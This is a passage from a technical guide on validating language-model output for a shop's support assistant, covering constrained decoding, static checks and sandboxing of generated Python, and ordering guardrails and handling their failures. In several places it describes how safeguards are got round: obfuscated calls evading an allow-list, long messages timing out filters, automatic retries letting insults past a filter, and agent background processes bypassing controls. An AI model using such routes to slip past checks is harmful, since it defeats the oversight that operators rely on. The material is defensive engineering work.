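Structured-output mode did worse overall, mostly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema, which accounted for 26 of the 30 lost outputs. Results on the other documents were mixed. Claude models produced valid output only for sports results. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6% to 51%, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%.

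The models failed on the financial filings in both modes. Each filing needed about 24,400 tokens of JSON, and in the prompt-only test many outputs had a stray comma or no content. Newer models have since replaced all six and may do better. A developer with hundreds of fields can also split the schema into sections, request each one separately and join the results in code.

### What constraints repaired in five small models

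In September 2026, Chavan tested whether constrained decoding makes small models reliable enough for structured output. The five models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the 14 tasks included filling in schemas, calling functions and extracting data from receipts. Each model did every task without constraints, with Outlines and with XGrammar. Both engines brought every model to 100% valid output. The table gives the XGrammar results:

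| Model | Valid output, unconstrained | Valid output, constrained | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

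A model that scored 78.6% failed three of the 14 tasks, and a model that scored 92.9% failed one. With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little.

Constrained decoding worked best on the receipts. Two models had read the prices correctly but written them as strings, such as "4.98" or "$4.98". When the engine blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the same prices as numbers, and their content score rose from 0 to 100%.

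Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest Qwen model only searched the web, with or without constraints, because the schema required only one call. Requiring two calls would have forced the model to write an email, but the email might not have been useful. The smallest Llama model made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

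### The dispute over answer quality

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a fixed format. Reddy and colleagues put the losses in this and two later studies at 10% to 30%. Critics replied that the 2024 study had used poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a JSON format with a field for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them.

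Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, revived the concern. Ray gave three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each, and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and software can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |

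Enforcing the schema nearly halved the number of correct answers. But many of the correct answers in the first column were in malformed JSON, so the number of usable answers hardly changed. The share of valid outputs with wrong answers changed more, rising from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a parser can't detect those errors. The effect varied by model, and one of the three became more accurate under the schema.

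In Ray's second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not the engine enforced the schema, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. All 104 faulty entries produced under enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the engine. They used MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, and six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The results for the largest were:

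| Method | Answer correct in any form | Answer correct and in valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.0% | Not applicable |
| Prompt that describes the JSON format | 70.8% | 47.0% |
| The same, with constrained decoding | 47.6% | 47.6% |

The paper attributes the drop to constrained decoding, because describing the format lowered the score by only 5 points and enforcing it lowered the score by another 23. The second column, from a separate experiment in the same paper, suggests a different explanation. Without the engine, the model found many more correct answers but often failed to put them in valid JSON. Across all six models, enforcing the format changed the share of answers that were both correct and valid by less than 4 points, so a shop whose software can read only valid JSON would have lost almost nothing by enforcing it.

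*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) makes this argument formally. For any valid sequence of tokens, constrained decoding divides the model's original probability for the sequence by the feasible mass at each step. The feasible mass is never more than 1, so the probability of a valid correct answer can't fall. In the kettle example, the original probability of `damaged_item` was 0.10 and the feasible masses were 0.65 and 0.20, so its probability under constrained decoding is 0.10 / (0.65 × 0.20) = 0.77.

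The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, that the schema permits the correct answer, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. It also applies to random sampling, so a program that always takes the most probable token could still lose a correct answer. The third assumption is the main point of disagreement with Reddy and colleagues, whose comparison of prompts credited correct answers in any format.

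The same mathematics makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. If the model's entries were nearly always valid without an engine, the feasible mass was close to 1 throughout, and blocking invalid tokens should have changed very little. Something else probably differed. The prompts may not have been identical, the engine may have blocked some valid JSON by requiring a particular order or spacing, or the validity check may have accepted something that the engine blocked. Ray did not isolate the cause but warns that results depend on the whole system, including the engine and its version.

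Nguyen and colleagues then compared constrained and unconstrained output from eleven open models, using the same prompt and format. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 89.6% to 91.6% when the engine also required exactly four letters. Rules about the answer's content helped more consistently than rules about format alone. This is a reason for the shop to list the five categories in the schema rather than accept any string.

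### Letting the model reason first

The studies agree more about what to do than about what causes the losses. Ray recommends letting the model work out the answer freely and constraining only the final output, as do Reddy and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues found that this often worked better than reasoning inside JSON.

Reddy and colleagues call their method draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft in any form. The program then adds the draft to the prompt and runs the model again, this time with the engine enforcing the format. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With the constraints but no draft, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft to copy from, it gave the correct answer, 14.

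On GSM8K, this raised the 1-billion-parameter model's share of correct and valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. On MATH500, the larger model improved from 47.6% to 58.6%. Drafts also helped when both methods had the same total number of tokens, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

The second step can still turn a correct draft into a wrong final answer. In four of the models, only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to correct final answers, and wrong drafts almost never did. The extra step increased the running time by 13% for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 36% for the smallest model.

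A more efficient method does everything in one reply. The model reasons freely, then writes a marker that starts the engine when it reaches the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways it can fail. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, it never writes an answer. If it skips the reasoning, it may never write the marker, and then the engine leaves the whole answer unconstrained.

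A third option is to put a reasoning field in the schema before the fields that depend on it. The order matters because the model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. In a small test by Ray with four models, the share of usable correct answers was 26.8% with an answer field alone, 36.5% with a reasoning field and 40.7% when the program applied the format afterwards.

Field names also affect the answers, because the model reads them as it writes. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed a field's name from "steps" to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt used the same long name, the smaller model reached 68.5%. Developers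 should therefore use the same field names in the prompt and the schema, and test again after renaming a field.

Filling in the shop's ticket takes little reasoning, since most of its fields copy or classify what the customer wrote. Calculating a refund on three items with a discount would take some, but the program can do that more reliably than the model.

### When to constrain and when to validate

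Constrained decoding suits the kettle ticket. The schema is small and stable, other software has to read every ticket, and each formatting error would otherwise require another call to the model. The case is stronger for small models, which make more of these errors. An engine would also have prevented all the code fences in Verma's study.

Validation alone is the better choice if the provider rejects the schema, or if the model rarely makes formatting errors and the developer's own tests show that constraints make its answers worse. Failed checks can also reveal gaps in the schema. If the model keeps returning `wrong_colour` as a category, staff may realise that the list needs another entry. Under constrained decoding, those tickets would be labelled `return` or `other`, and staff would not notice the missing category.

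Required fields can be more dangerous. If a customer hasn't ordered anything yet, a retry loop may lead the model to invent an order number, but an engine forces it to do so on the first attempt, without any error. The shop should allow an empty value before it turns on constrained decoding:

```json
"order_number": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^[A-Z]-[0-9]{5}$"}
```

Many systems use both methods because each covers faults that the other misses. The engine saves retries, and the validator catches replies that break rules the engine doesn't enforce or that end before the JSON is complete. Code that runs after generation must also compare the fields with each other and with the order records, which the engine can't access.

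A shop that runs its own model can also have the engine record the feasible mass at each step as a check. A low value at the category field means that most of the probability was on words outside the list. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between total feasible mass and correct answers across many drafts. Their test used maths problems, so the shop would have to find out whether the correlation also holds for tickets. If it does, staff could review the tickets with the lowest values first.

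## Checking generated Python code

The shop's staff also use a language model to write short Python scripts, for example to add up a month's refunds or delete old files. A script can do damage as soon as somebody runs it, so most checks analyze the code without running it, and only the last ones run it.

"Valid Python" means that the text parses under the grammar of a stated Python version. The version matters because the grammar changes. For example, `print "Refund sent"` is valid in Python 2 but not in Python 3, and a `match` statement parses in Python 3.10 but not in 3.9.

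### How a syntax check works

A parser splits the text into names, numbers and symbols and tries to fit them to the grammar's rules. If it succeeds, it produces a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together. For `refund = price * 100`, the tree is:

```
Module(
    body=[
        Assign(
            targets=[
                Name(id='refund', ctx=Store())],
            value=BinOp(
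                left=Name(id='price', ctx=Load()),
                op=Mult(),
                right=Constant(value=100)))])
```

The parser doesn't do the multiplication or check that `price` exists. A validator can build this tree with Python's *ast*, a module in the standard library:

```python
import ast

def find_syntax_error(code: str) -> str | None:
    try:
        ast.parse(code)
    except SyntaxError as error:
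        return f"line {error.lineno}: {error.msg}"
    return None
```

For `print("Refund sent"`, this returns `line 1: '(' was never closed`, which a retry loop can send back to the model.

The module can try to apply an older version's grammar, but the result may differ from what that version's own parser would produce. The shop should therefore run the validator on the same version of Python as its scripts. Python's documentation also warns that a very large or complex text can crash the interpreter, so the validator should run in a separate process.

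Some text parses but can't run. For example, `return 42` produces a tree, but it doesn't compile outside a function. Calling `compile` instead of `ast.parse` catches this without running the code. An empty reply also parses, as does the single word "Sorry", which Python reads as a variable name, so the validator should also check that the tree contains the function the shop asked for.

Guardrails AI offers a ready-made validator, ValidPython, that works the same way. An example in its documentation runs it on a function that lacks a colon and uses the old form of `print`. The validator returns "Syntax error: expected ':'" and doesn't mention `print`, so a model that fixes only the reported error will fail again. Developers can choose what happens after a failure, such as raising an exception or asking the model again. The default is `noop`, short for "no operation", so they have to change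 it for the check to block anything.

### Names, types and permitted calls

A linter looks for likely mistakes and poor style. `refund = prcie * 100` is valid Python syntax, and the misspelt name causes an error only when Python runs that line. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 faulty programs that models wrote in four compiled languages, where a compiler reports undefined names before the program runs. Undeclared variables and missing imports were common even in code from larger commercial models. Python's compiler doesn't check for these errors, so the shop needs a linter to find them before the code runs. The linter should block code with undefined names but not code that only has style warnings.

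A type checker tests whether code uses each value in a way its type allows. For example, it can report a function that divides a string by a number. If it has a description of a library, it can also report calls to functions the library doesn't contain. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found that models used nonexistent library features in 8% to 40% of their answers, depending on the model and the tasks.

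The study also tested two type checkers, mypy and Pyright. On GPT-4's answers to a set of data-science tasks, Pyright caught 62% of the faulty programs, but half of the programs it flagged were fine. On a broader set of tasks, it caught only 20%. Based on a manual review of the errors, the study estimates that even an ideal tool of this kind could catch only 48.5% to 77% of them. The models tested are old, and newer ones probably invent fewer functions, but a type checker still can't tell whether a calculation is the right one.

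The shop can also use the syntax tree to enforce a list of permitted imports and calls. A short program visits every node, collects the names of the modules and functions, and rejects any that aren't on the list. Invariant Labs provides guardrail rules that check code this way when an agent sends it to a Python tool. The list also blocks packages that the model has invented. These are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often invent, as Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out.

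Inspecting the syntax tree finds only names written out in the code. For example, `getattr(shutil, "rm" + "tree")(folder)` deletes a folder, but no call in its tree has the name `rmtree`. The shop can ban `getattr` too, but Python has many other ways to reach a function indirectly.

A security scanner searches for known insecure patterns, such as a database query that includes a customer's text unchanged. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common scanners. Bandit builds a syntax tree and runs a set of tests on it, Semgrep matches rules that resemble the source code, and CodeQL can follow data from one function to another. None of them is likely to detect a script that refunds the wrong customer, because its code looks like the code for a correct refund.

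### Tests and isolated execution

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can detect incorrect behavior only on those inputs. If the same model writes the function and its tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

A test can also reject correct code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) used a public set of problems whose tests call a function by a name that the instructions don't give. When Fetanat added the names to the instructions, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%.

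Since no program can determine from the text what every other program will do, the shop should also limit the damage that a script can cause. It can run the script in a disposable container or virtual machine that has:

- a copy of only the files that the script needs
- no network access, or access only to named addresses
- no passwords or keys
- limits on time and memory.

The tests should run there too, because they execute the same untrusted code. Afterwards, the shop can compare the files with the originals to see what the script changed. A clean run doesn't prove the script is safe with other data.

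The operating system has to enforce these limits. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. Five of them, including background processes that keep running after the original call has finished, bypass every control the paper considers that runs outside the kernel.

### One function through every check

Suppose a member of staff asks for a function that deletes the files exported for one order, and the model writes:

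```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

def delete_export(exports: Path, order_number: str) -> None:
    """Delete the files exported for one order."""
    shutil.rmtree(exports / order_number)
```

The function deletes the folder `exports/A-20417` when the order number is A-20417. But some customers haven't ordered anything, and their records may contain an empty string instead of an order number. In Python, `exports / ""` is the `exports` folder itself, so the function would delete every customer's files.

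| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Passes |
| Linter | Passes, because every name exists |
| Type checker | Passes, because an empty string is still a string |
| Permitted calls | Fails if the shop bans `rmtree`, but so would a correct version |
| Security scanner | Passes, unless it has a rule about deleting folders whose names come from input |
| Test with A-20417 | Passes |
| Test with an empty order number | Fails, because the whole folder is gone |
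| Isolated execution | Deletes only a copy, and reveals the fault if the data include an empty order number |

The fault first appears in a test with an empty order number, if somebody thought to write one. The type checker would have caught the fault if the calling code had represented the missing order number as `None`, because `None` isn't a string.

The repair is to check the order number before deleting anything:

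```python
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z]-[0-9]{5}", order_number):
        raise ValueError("invalid order number")
```

With `import re` at the top of the file, this also rejects `..`, which refers to the folder above `exports`.

### Meta's CodeShield

CodeShield is a security scanner for code that language models write. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of agent guardrails that Meta uses in its own products, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

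Meta's *CodeShield* documentation describes a two-stage scanner that covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The first stage is a quick scan that takes less than 100 milliseconds. If it finds a possible problem, a more thorough scan follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's use, the quick scan was enough for about 90% of inputs.

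Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* runs the scanner on two replies. The scanner allows code that calculates a sine wave and blocks code that stores passwords using MD5, an outdated hash function. The report for the blocked reply lists three problems, all about the same call to MD5, so the number of findings is a poor measure of how bad the code is. The blocked code also has an extra closing parenthesis that would stop it from running. The report doesn't list this error, so a developer who uses CodeShield still needs a syntax check.

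*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide to using the scanner with a coding agent, cites a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on a labelled set of insecure code. Recall can be much lower on weaknesses with no recognisable pattern.

### How often code parses, works and is secure

Fetanat had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, write 128 answers to each of 421 short Python problems. 99.6% of the answers parsed, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 44% of the problems, partly because of the missing function names.

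Two versions of the model with extra training did much worse: 37% and 33% of their answers parsed. Most of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket. Fetanat couldn't find the cause, which may have been a fault in how the software loaded those versions. A larger language model that judged the answers without running them approved 61% of the invalid answers from one version. A company that uses a model to review code should therefore also run a parser, and record the share of code that parses to catch a sudden drop.

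Code that works may still be insecure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 380,800 programs from 32 models, covering 119 tasks in Python and four other languages. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers ran ordinary tests on each program, then ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed the ordinary tests 94% of the time but passed both the ordinary and security tests only 66% of the time, so about three in ten of its working programs were insecure. That gap of 28 percentage points was the widest among the newest flagship models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was the narrowest, at 13 points.

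*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar figure from the same set of tasks. Of the working programs from four open-weight models, 29.2% failed the security tests. Results for agents that work on whole projects may be worse. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study in which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

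Newer models in de Moura and colleagues' study wrote more secure code overall, but some brought back weaknesses that their predecessors had nearly eliminated. The shop should therefore repeat its security tests whenever it changes models. Nearly all the models also produced code that writes outside text to log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of model. When programs had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, so the models nearly always did.

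Human programmers make such mistakes too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions from public projects with versions that models wrote from the functions' descriptions. Scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in the human code. In C, the human code had more of the severe problems. Scanners also flagged security problems in code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about a third of 600 tasks, but Improta and colleagues had chosen tasks that tend to cause problems, and a scanner's finding doesn't prove that the code has a weakness.

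### What scanners miss

Lunghi and colleagues compared scanners' findings with independent security checks on three sets of Python tasks. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Tasks | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure | Insecure working programs that a scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus: 140 tasks that target common weaknesses | 82.6% | 31.4% | 4.2% |
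| BaxBench: 84 web applications | 65.9% | 38.9% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy: 73 tasks chosen because scanners flag the solutions | 96.3% | 52.5% | 93.8% |

The scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, missed almost all the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus because many of them have no pattern that a rule can match. On RiskyPy they caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only by flagging 90% of all working programs. Of the flagged programs, 48% were insecure, compared with 46% of all working programs, so a flag barely raised the chance that a program was insecure. The RiskyPy figures are less certain because a language model judged which programs were secure. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them.

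Sending a scanner's findings back to the model can improve its code. Lunghi and colleagues stopped the model when Semgrep flagged a line, removed that line and everything after it, and added the warning to the prompt. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Having the model criticise and revise its own code without a scanner did almost as well, at 63.5%, but used about ten times as many tokens. Neither method significantly improved results for the two older Qwen models in the study.

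A developer who measured success by the scanner's own findings would have overestimated the gain. The share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no findings rose 47 points, from 10% to 57%, while security improved by 12 points.

Warnings can also make a model break working code. The BaxBench applications have to accept connections from outside their container, but one Semgrep rule flags this as a risk. The models had instructions to prioritize the task, yet they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. DeepSeek's share of working applications fell from 66% to 48%. Successful attacks also became rarer, partly because nobody could reach the applications. The shop should switch off rules that conflict with what its scripts have to do before it puts a scanner in a retry loop, and rerun the functional tests after every repair.

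## Running filters and validators together and handling their failures

The support assistant needs a filter for harmful content, a personal-data filter, a schema check and a check against the order records. The shop's developers have to decide what order these run in and what happens when one fails. They also have to keep the checks from interfering with each other, since masking a name, for example, can make a reply too long for its schema.

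### An order for the support assistant

A sensible sequence for one ticket is:

1. Screen the customer's message, so that staff learn about threats or mentions of suicide whatever the model replies. If another company runs the model, replace personal data with placeholders at this point.
2. Generate the ticket, using constrained decoding if the provider supports the schema.
3. Read the stop reason, which is the provider's code for why the model stopped writing. A refusal or a half-finished ticket needs a different response from a badly formatted one.
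4. Parse the ticket and validate it against the schema and the order records. This takes almost no time, and the program will replace any ticket that fails, so filtering the ticket first could be wasted work.
5. Extract the free text, which is only the `reply` field, and restore any details that the program replaced in step 1.
6. Filter the reply for harmful content, with the customer's message as context.
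7. Mask personal data that doesn't belong in the reply.
8. Validate the ticket again if restoring or masking changed a field.
9. Pay the refund and send the reply.

The filter should receive the parsed text because JSON allows any letter to be written as a numeric code. For example, `\u0069diot` is a valid way to write "idiot" in JSON, and the customer would see "idiot".

The second validation catches errors that masking introduces. Replacing "Ben" with `<PRIVATE_PERSON>` adds 13 characters, which puts a 590-character reply over the 600-character limit. If the program runs the personal-data filter on the whole ticket by mistake, the filter may also mask the order number, which then no longer matches its pattern.

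The refund comes last because the shop can't easily recover money if a later check blocks the ticket. The program should also attach a request number to each payment so that the payment system can reject duplicates. Otherwise, if the connection drops and the program tries again, it could refund the same kettle twice.

eBay once ran such checks as separate services. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, describe two problems with that design. Each service added delay, with more whenever a failure led to a retry, and different teams wrote slightly different versions of the same rule. eBay now runs the personal-data, moderation and schema checks in one layer with shared settings. The paper doesn't compare the delays before and after the change, so it's unclear how much time this saved.

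### What can run in parallel

The shop can run the input filter alongside the model, but it has to replace personal data before it calls the model because the replacement changes what the model receives. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library separates these steps in the same way. A "preflight" stage runs before the model call, an input stage runs alongside it, and an output stage runs on the result.

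After generation, the harmful-content filter and the personal-data detector can read the reply at the same time, but the program should wait for both before it masks anything. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, a guide to the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, warns that input checks that change the text can cause errors when they run in parallel. The harassment filter might receive the original or the masked text depending on which check finished first, so the same message could pass once and fail the next time.

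The data company Databricks avoids this problem by fixing the order. According to its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, all blocking checks run in parallel, and a single masking check follows if they all pass. The delay is therefore the time taken by the slowest blocking check plus the masking check. Databricks allows up to 30 seconds for each check, including a second attempt. Checking both the input and the output could therefore add up to two minutes, so a customer-service chat needs a shorter time limit.

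Checks can be much faster than that. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* uses a model with 30 billion parameters to judge each message and reply. In a load test, half the calls finished within 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% within 57 to 61, not counting network delays. The model generates only one token per verdict, and about 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions that the server processes once and reuses.

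### Matching the response to the failure

Each kind of failure needs its own response:

| Failure | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON or a broken schema rule | Retry once with the errors, then pass to staff | Another attempt often repairs it |
| The model ran out of tokens | Raise the limit, then retry | The old limit may cut the ticket off again |
| The refund exceeds the order value | Pass to staff | On a retry, the model may just choose a smaller number |
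| The model refused | Send a fixed message and offer a member of staff | The refusal may be correct |
| The filter flagged the reply as harmful | Block it, send a fixed message and pass to staff | A retry gives the filter another chance to miss |
| The reply contains a courier's private number | Mask the number | The rest of the reply is still useful |
| A check did not finish | Repeat the check, then hold the reply | The reply may be fine |

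A fixed message might be "Thank you for your message. A colleague will reply today." The program can send it without further checks because the shop's staff wrote it.

### Why the program shouldn't retry blocked replies automatically

Suppose a customer has found a message that makes the model write an insulting reply nine times out of ten. The filter catches 84% of insults and never flags a harmless reply. The chance that an insult reaches the customer on the first attempt is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. The chance that the filter blocks the reply is 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756. If the program makes up to three retries after a block, the chance that it eventually delivers an insult is

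$$0.144 \times (1 + 0.756 + 0.756^2 + 0.756^3) \approx 0.40$$

The retries raise the risk from 14% to 40% if the filter's mistakes are independent. The increase is smaller if the filter makes the same mistake on every similar insult, but retries still can't make the filter more accurate.

Retries also do little to fix false positives. If the filter wrongly flags a reply about a scalded arm, the next reply will probably mention the scald too. Retrying a blocked input is even less useful, since the filter receives the same text again.

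A retry makes more sense if something has changed. For refusals, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to read the details of the refusal and try a fallback model. That model might answer a kettle complaint that the first one refused by mistake. But if the customer did ask for something harmful, the fallback model might provide it. The shop should therefore use a fallback model only if the input filter passed the message.

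eBay's system generates several drafts at once and chooses the best, which carries a similar risk. It gives each draft $y$ a compliance score:

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $g_j(y)$ measures from 0 to 1 how well the draft satisfies check $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that check. The system stops as soon as a draft reaches a set threshold. Agaram Sundar and Morabia report that a typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. They define compliance as a weighted score, so this figure doesn't mean that 91% of documents obey every rule.

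An average lets good formatting make up for a privacy leak. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that passes nine but reveals a stranger's address scores 0.9. The shop should reject any draft that fails a safety or privacy check, and use a score only to choose among the rest. Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it returns the best draft when time runs out, even if the score is below the threshold. In the paper's description of the system, such drafts go to human review.

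### When a check itself fails

A filter can time out, crash or return something the program can't read. The developer has to choose whether to let the text through or block it when that happens. OpenAI and Databricks have opposite defaults for this choice.

When a check fails to run, OpenAI's guardrails library by default lets the text through, as if the check had found nothing. For example, if a developer misspells the name of a filter's model, the product runs without that filter and raises no exception. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", which is confusing because it removes protection. A stricter setting raises an exception instead.

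Databricks blocks the request if a check fails, times out or returns an unreadable verdict. This is safer, but a small mistake can stop the whole service. Databricks' filters are language models that must return their verdicts as JSON, so if a developer's own prompt tells the model to answer "YES or NO", the program can't parse the verdict and blocks the text. A filter built on a language model therefore needs its own output validator.

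Suppose an outage leaves 100 of the shop's replies unchecked, and one reply in 1,000 is harmful. Sending them all would deliver 0.1 harmful replies on average, while holding them all would delay 100 customers. A shop that would accept 50 needless reviews to stop one harmful reply should, by this calculation, send them all.

But the calculation assumes that failures are random, and an attacker may discover that a very long message makes the filter time out. Uber's guardrail rejects messages over a length limit before the classifier runs, which affects 2.1% of its production traffic. If the program treated those rejections as passes, an attacker could avoid the filter by writing a long message.

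The shop should repeat a failed check once, then try a second filter, and hold the reply if that fails too. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, part of a gateway that connects programs to many models, lets developers set up such a chain. If the input filter is down, the assistant can still answer ordinary complaints, because the output filter still checks its replies. The shop should not issue refunds while the validator in front of the payment system is down.

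### Refusals and unfinished tickets

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't fit the ticket's schema, so OpenAI's structured-output mode returns it in a separate field called `refusal`. A program that ignores this field will find no ticket and may start retrying as if the model had made a formatting mistake. Anthropic's API signals a refusal through the stop reason in a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

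A shop that runs its own constrained-decoding engine has no separate field for refusals unless its developers create one. The engine blocks plain-text refusals, so the model has to put the refusal in `reply` and still fill in the other fields. The schema should allow harmless values for those fields, such as an empty order number, a refund of 0 and a category like `declined`.

An unfinished ticket can also look like a formatting mistake. If the text stops at `"order_number": "A-204`, the parser reports an unclosed string, but the cause may be a token limit or a content filter that interrupted the model. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface reports these causes as `length` and `content_filter`, and the program should check for them before parsing the text.

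Retrying without reading the stop reason can make the problem worse. If the conversation has filled the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, a retry loop adds the rejected ticket and the error, making the conversation even longer. Repairing the JSON automatically is also risky. If the ticket stops at `"refund_amount": 3`, adding a closing bracket can make it valid, but the customer then receives 3 instead of 34.50.

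### Misleading error codes

Some services report a content block as a technical error. Microsoft's *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app* explains that an unsafe prompt produces the code "400 Bad Request", which programmers usually associate with a malformed request. Databricks uses the same code when a guardrail blocks a request or a reply. A monitoring system that counts these codes as bugs might alert a developer when a guardrail blocks a customer's profanity. Databricks includes the guardrail's name in the error message, so a program can distinguish a block from a malformed request if it reads the message as well as the code.

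The opposite mistake also occurs. AI SDK's *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a help page for a TypeScript software kit, describes a schema error that appears as a `content-filter` stop, which suggests harmful content. The error occurs when developers mark a field as `.optional()` or `.nullish()`, because OpenAI's structured-output mode doesn't support fields that the model may leave out. Developers can fix this by using `.nullable()`, which requires the field but allows its value to be null.

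A developer who trusts the error code might spend hours looking for offensive text in a complaint about a kettle. To find the cause quickly, the developer can send a harmless message with the same schema, then the original message with no schema. If the harmless message also fails and the original succeeds, the schema is at fault.

### Moderation scores that arrive with the reply

With inline moderation, OpenAI returns moderation scores along with the model's output. This saves a separate call but can't screen the input before the model responds. When a user raised this objection in *New feature*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the official reply recommended the separate moderation service for screening input.

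The scores also don't cover the schema. This rarely matters, because developers usually write the schema themselves. But if the shop built its list of permitted values from outside sellers' product names, an abusive name or one containing instructions to the model would reach the model unscored.

Safe refusals can also raise flags, so a program that treats every flag alike may alert the developers even when the model behaved correctly. Handling refusals before the output filter prevents this, because the program replaces the model's wording with the shop's fixed message, leaving no model text to filter.

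If the program adds a customer's message to the conversation history before checking it, a blocked message goes back to the model on every later turn. OpenAI therefore tells developers to add messages only after the checks pass. The shop should still record the block elsewhere, because repeated threats matter even if none of them enters the history.

### Streaming

Checking a reply while the user reads it is harder than checking a finished one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails does it. The toolkit collects 200 tokens, checks them, and includes the last 50 when it checks the next 200, so that a sentence split between two chunks stays readable. By default, the user receives each chunk before the check runs. If the check finds a violation, the stream ends with an error message in JSON, but the user already has the text. Developers have to set `stream_first`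 to `False` to hold each chunk until it passes.

Smaller chunks appear sooner but need more checks. An earlier version of NVIDIA's documentation gives five checks for a 1,024-token reply split into chunks of 256 tokens, and eleven for chunks of 128.

A guardrail that runs alongside the model also has to keep up with it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the guardrail's time per decision by the model's time per token. If a guardrail checks every token and takes 25 milliseconds per check, while the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, the ratio is 1.25. By the time the model has written 100 tokens, the guardrail has checked only 80, so the customer may have read up to 20 unchecked tokens. If the program instead holds text back until it has been checked, the customer receives it at the guardrail's speed.

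Databricks rejects streaming requests if the developer has set up any output guardrails. OpenAI's inline moderation scores arrive only when the whole reply is complete, so developers can't use them to stop a stream partway.

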